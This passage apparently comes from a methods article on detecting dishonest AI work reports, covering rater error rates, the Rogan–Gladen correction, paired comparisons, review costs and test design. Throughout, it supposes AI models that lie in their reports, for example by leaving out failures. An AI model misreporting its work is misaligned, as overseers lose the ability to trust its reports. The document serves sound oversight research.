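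Another precaution, supported only by argument, is to match the two responses on length and tone so that a preference for confident prose doesn't affect the comparison. A reviewer could ask for several alternatives and use the one closest in style to the suspect response. Editing a response to match is riskier, because deleting a word like "probably" changes the response's claim. Matching can also hide evidence, since a dishonest report may be short because it leaves out the failures.

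### Rating 1,000 responses

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 work reports are dishonest. A rater catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones.

| | Dishonest | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or 29.6%. The flagged share is 13.5%, almost three times the base rate.

The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the flagged share. Rogan and Gladen published it for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to AI judges. Let θ be the base rate, c the share of dishonest responses that the rater catches, and f the share of honest ones that the rater wrongly flags. The flagged share p is then

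p = cθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f)/(c − f) = (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05.

The formula recovers the 5% base rate but doesn't show which 50 reports are dishonest. It also requires good estimates of the rater's error rates, which reviewers can get by having the rater judge anchors. With 100 honest anchors, the estimate of f would typically be off by about 3 percentage points. An estimate of 8% instead of 10% would give a corrected base rate of 7.6%, and an estimate of 13% would give 0.7%. False alarms matter this much because honest reports are so common, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also found for rare violations of content rules.

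Reviewers should report a margin of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured an AI classifier's error rates on 164 examples, then repeated the correction for those errors 10,000 times with resampled data to see how much the corrected result varied.

The correction fails if the judge flags nothing, because no formula can recover a base rate from zero flags. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge flagged nothing in one batch of customer transactions.

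The formula can also mislead when reviewers take the rater's error rates from one model and apply them to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this assumes the rater makes the same errors on both models. If a new model also lies in 5% of its reports but the rater catches only half of those lies, the flagged share falls to 12%. With the old error rates, the formula then estimates that the new model lies in only 2.9% of its reports, so it looks more honest only because its lies are harder to catch.

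### Comparing the flagged responses

Pairing the 135 flagged reports at random and asking which report in each pair is less honest would be a poor use of comparison. A forced-choice evaluator who is right 76% of the time on pairs with one honest and one dishonest report would mark 67 reports, of which about 27 (40%) would be dishonest. The other 13 dishonest reports would be missed. Even with a perfect evaluator, only about half of the marked reports would be dishonest, because both reports are honest in about 33 of the 67 pairs.

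It is better to compare each flagged report with the same model's answer to the same question when it had no incentive to lie, and to let the evaluator clear the report. Precision, the share of flags that are right, then depends on how often the evaluator confirms the two kinds of flag:

(dishonest confirmed)/(honest confirmed) = (40/95) × (share of dishonest flags confirmed)/(share of honest flags confirmed).

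Precision improves only if the evaluator confirms a larger share of the flags on dishonest outputs than of the flags on honest ones. The table shows the effect under different assumptions.

| Assumption about the comparison | Dishonest flags confirmed | Honest flags confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its errors are independent of the rater's | 80% (32) | 10% (9.5) | 77.1% |
| It repeats some of the rater's errors | 80% (32) | 40% (38) | 45.7% |
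| It adds no useful evidence | 80% (32) | 80% (76) | 29.6% |
| A polished style misleads the evaluator | 60% (24) | 90% (85.5) | 21.9% |

The first row is optimistic because the rater has already flagged the 95 honest reports, and a second evaluator may well distrust them for the same reason, such as a hesitant tone. Errors in the rating and the comparison are more likely to be independent if the comparison adds new evidence, such as a neutral answer that contradicts the report. Using a different evaluator may also help, but not if both evaluators favor confident prose.

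Even in the first row, the review catches only 32 of the 50 dishonest reports. The rater missed ten, and the comparison then wrongly cleared eight more. A reviewer who investigates only flagged reports also can't tell how many the rater missed. Walter describes the same problem in medicine in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, where doctors usually confirm only positive test results. Randomly checking unflagged reports helps, but the sample has to be large. A sample of 100 from the 865 unflagged reports would include none of the ten missed dishonest reports about 29% of the time.

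### Counting the cost

Rating 1,000 reports takes as many judgments as comparing each one with its own alternative, but the comparisons require evaluators to read 2,000 responses instead of 1,000. The two-stage review requires 1,270 readings, because evaluators reread the 135 flagged reports alongside 135 alternatives. Those 270 extra readings take about as much effort as rating each flagged report twice more, so the comparison stage is worthwhile only if it works better than two more ratings.

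Ranking several responses at a time can also reduce how much reviewers have to read. In a simulation with 1,000 texts, Haak and Schaer compared 24 rounds of paired comparisons with three rounds of ranking ten texts at a time. The paired comparisons required 24,000 readings and the rankings only 3,000, but their results correlated about equally well with the true order (.92 and .93).

Real evaluators may save less time than this suggests. In the exam exercises Benton and colleagues describe, ranking four scripts took about three times as long as comparing two. A review that uses rankings should therefore also measure how long they take.

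### How to test the formats fairly

A fair test, like a set of anchors, needs responses that researchers know to be honest or dishonest without relying on the evaluators' judgments. The test should include honest mistakes, so that evaluators can't succeed just by spotting false statements.

Researchers would then assign evaluators at random to one format, with the same responses, instructions and amount of reading. With 400 responses, one group could give 400 graded ratings while another made 200 comparisons. The instructions should match because they can affect which format performs better. Gill found that exam marks usually performed better than comparisons, but he cites an earlier study in which examiners were better at comparing scripts than at judging them singly, which they did without a mark scheme.

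A third group should see both responses and rate each one. If this group detects dishonesty better than the evaluators who see one response at a time, seeing both responses helped. If the evaluators who choose between the responses do better still, choosing between them helped too.

The test should include pairs with one honest and one dishonest response, pairs where both are honest, and pairs where both are dishonest, with results reported separately for each type. On the mixed pairs, researchers can check whether evaluators are right more often when they choose between the responses directly than when the choice is inferred from two graded ratings. On the other pairs, they can measure how often evaluators flag honest responses or miss dishonest ones. They can then weight the results by how common each type would be in real use.

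Overall accuracy can depend heavily on the mix of pairs. Landesberg notes that 500 of the 7,000 pairs in his main comparison were easy controls, which inflated the overall result because GPT-5 got almost all of them right. When GPT-5 compared responses that it had scored equally, its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for pairs with similar reference scores to 94.1% for pairs with very different ones.

The test should also include polished and clumsy versions of both honest and dishonest responses. If style distracts reviewers more when they compare responses, accuracy should fall further in paired comparisons than in ratings when the lie is polished and the truth is clumsy. When the lie is clumsier than the truth, the same bias would make comparison look better at detecting dishonesty than it is.

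With 20% less noise, accuracy should rise from 76.0% to 81.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 970 judgments of mixed pairs in each format. They would need more in practice, because judgments by the same evaluator or about the same response are not independent.
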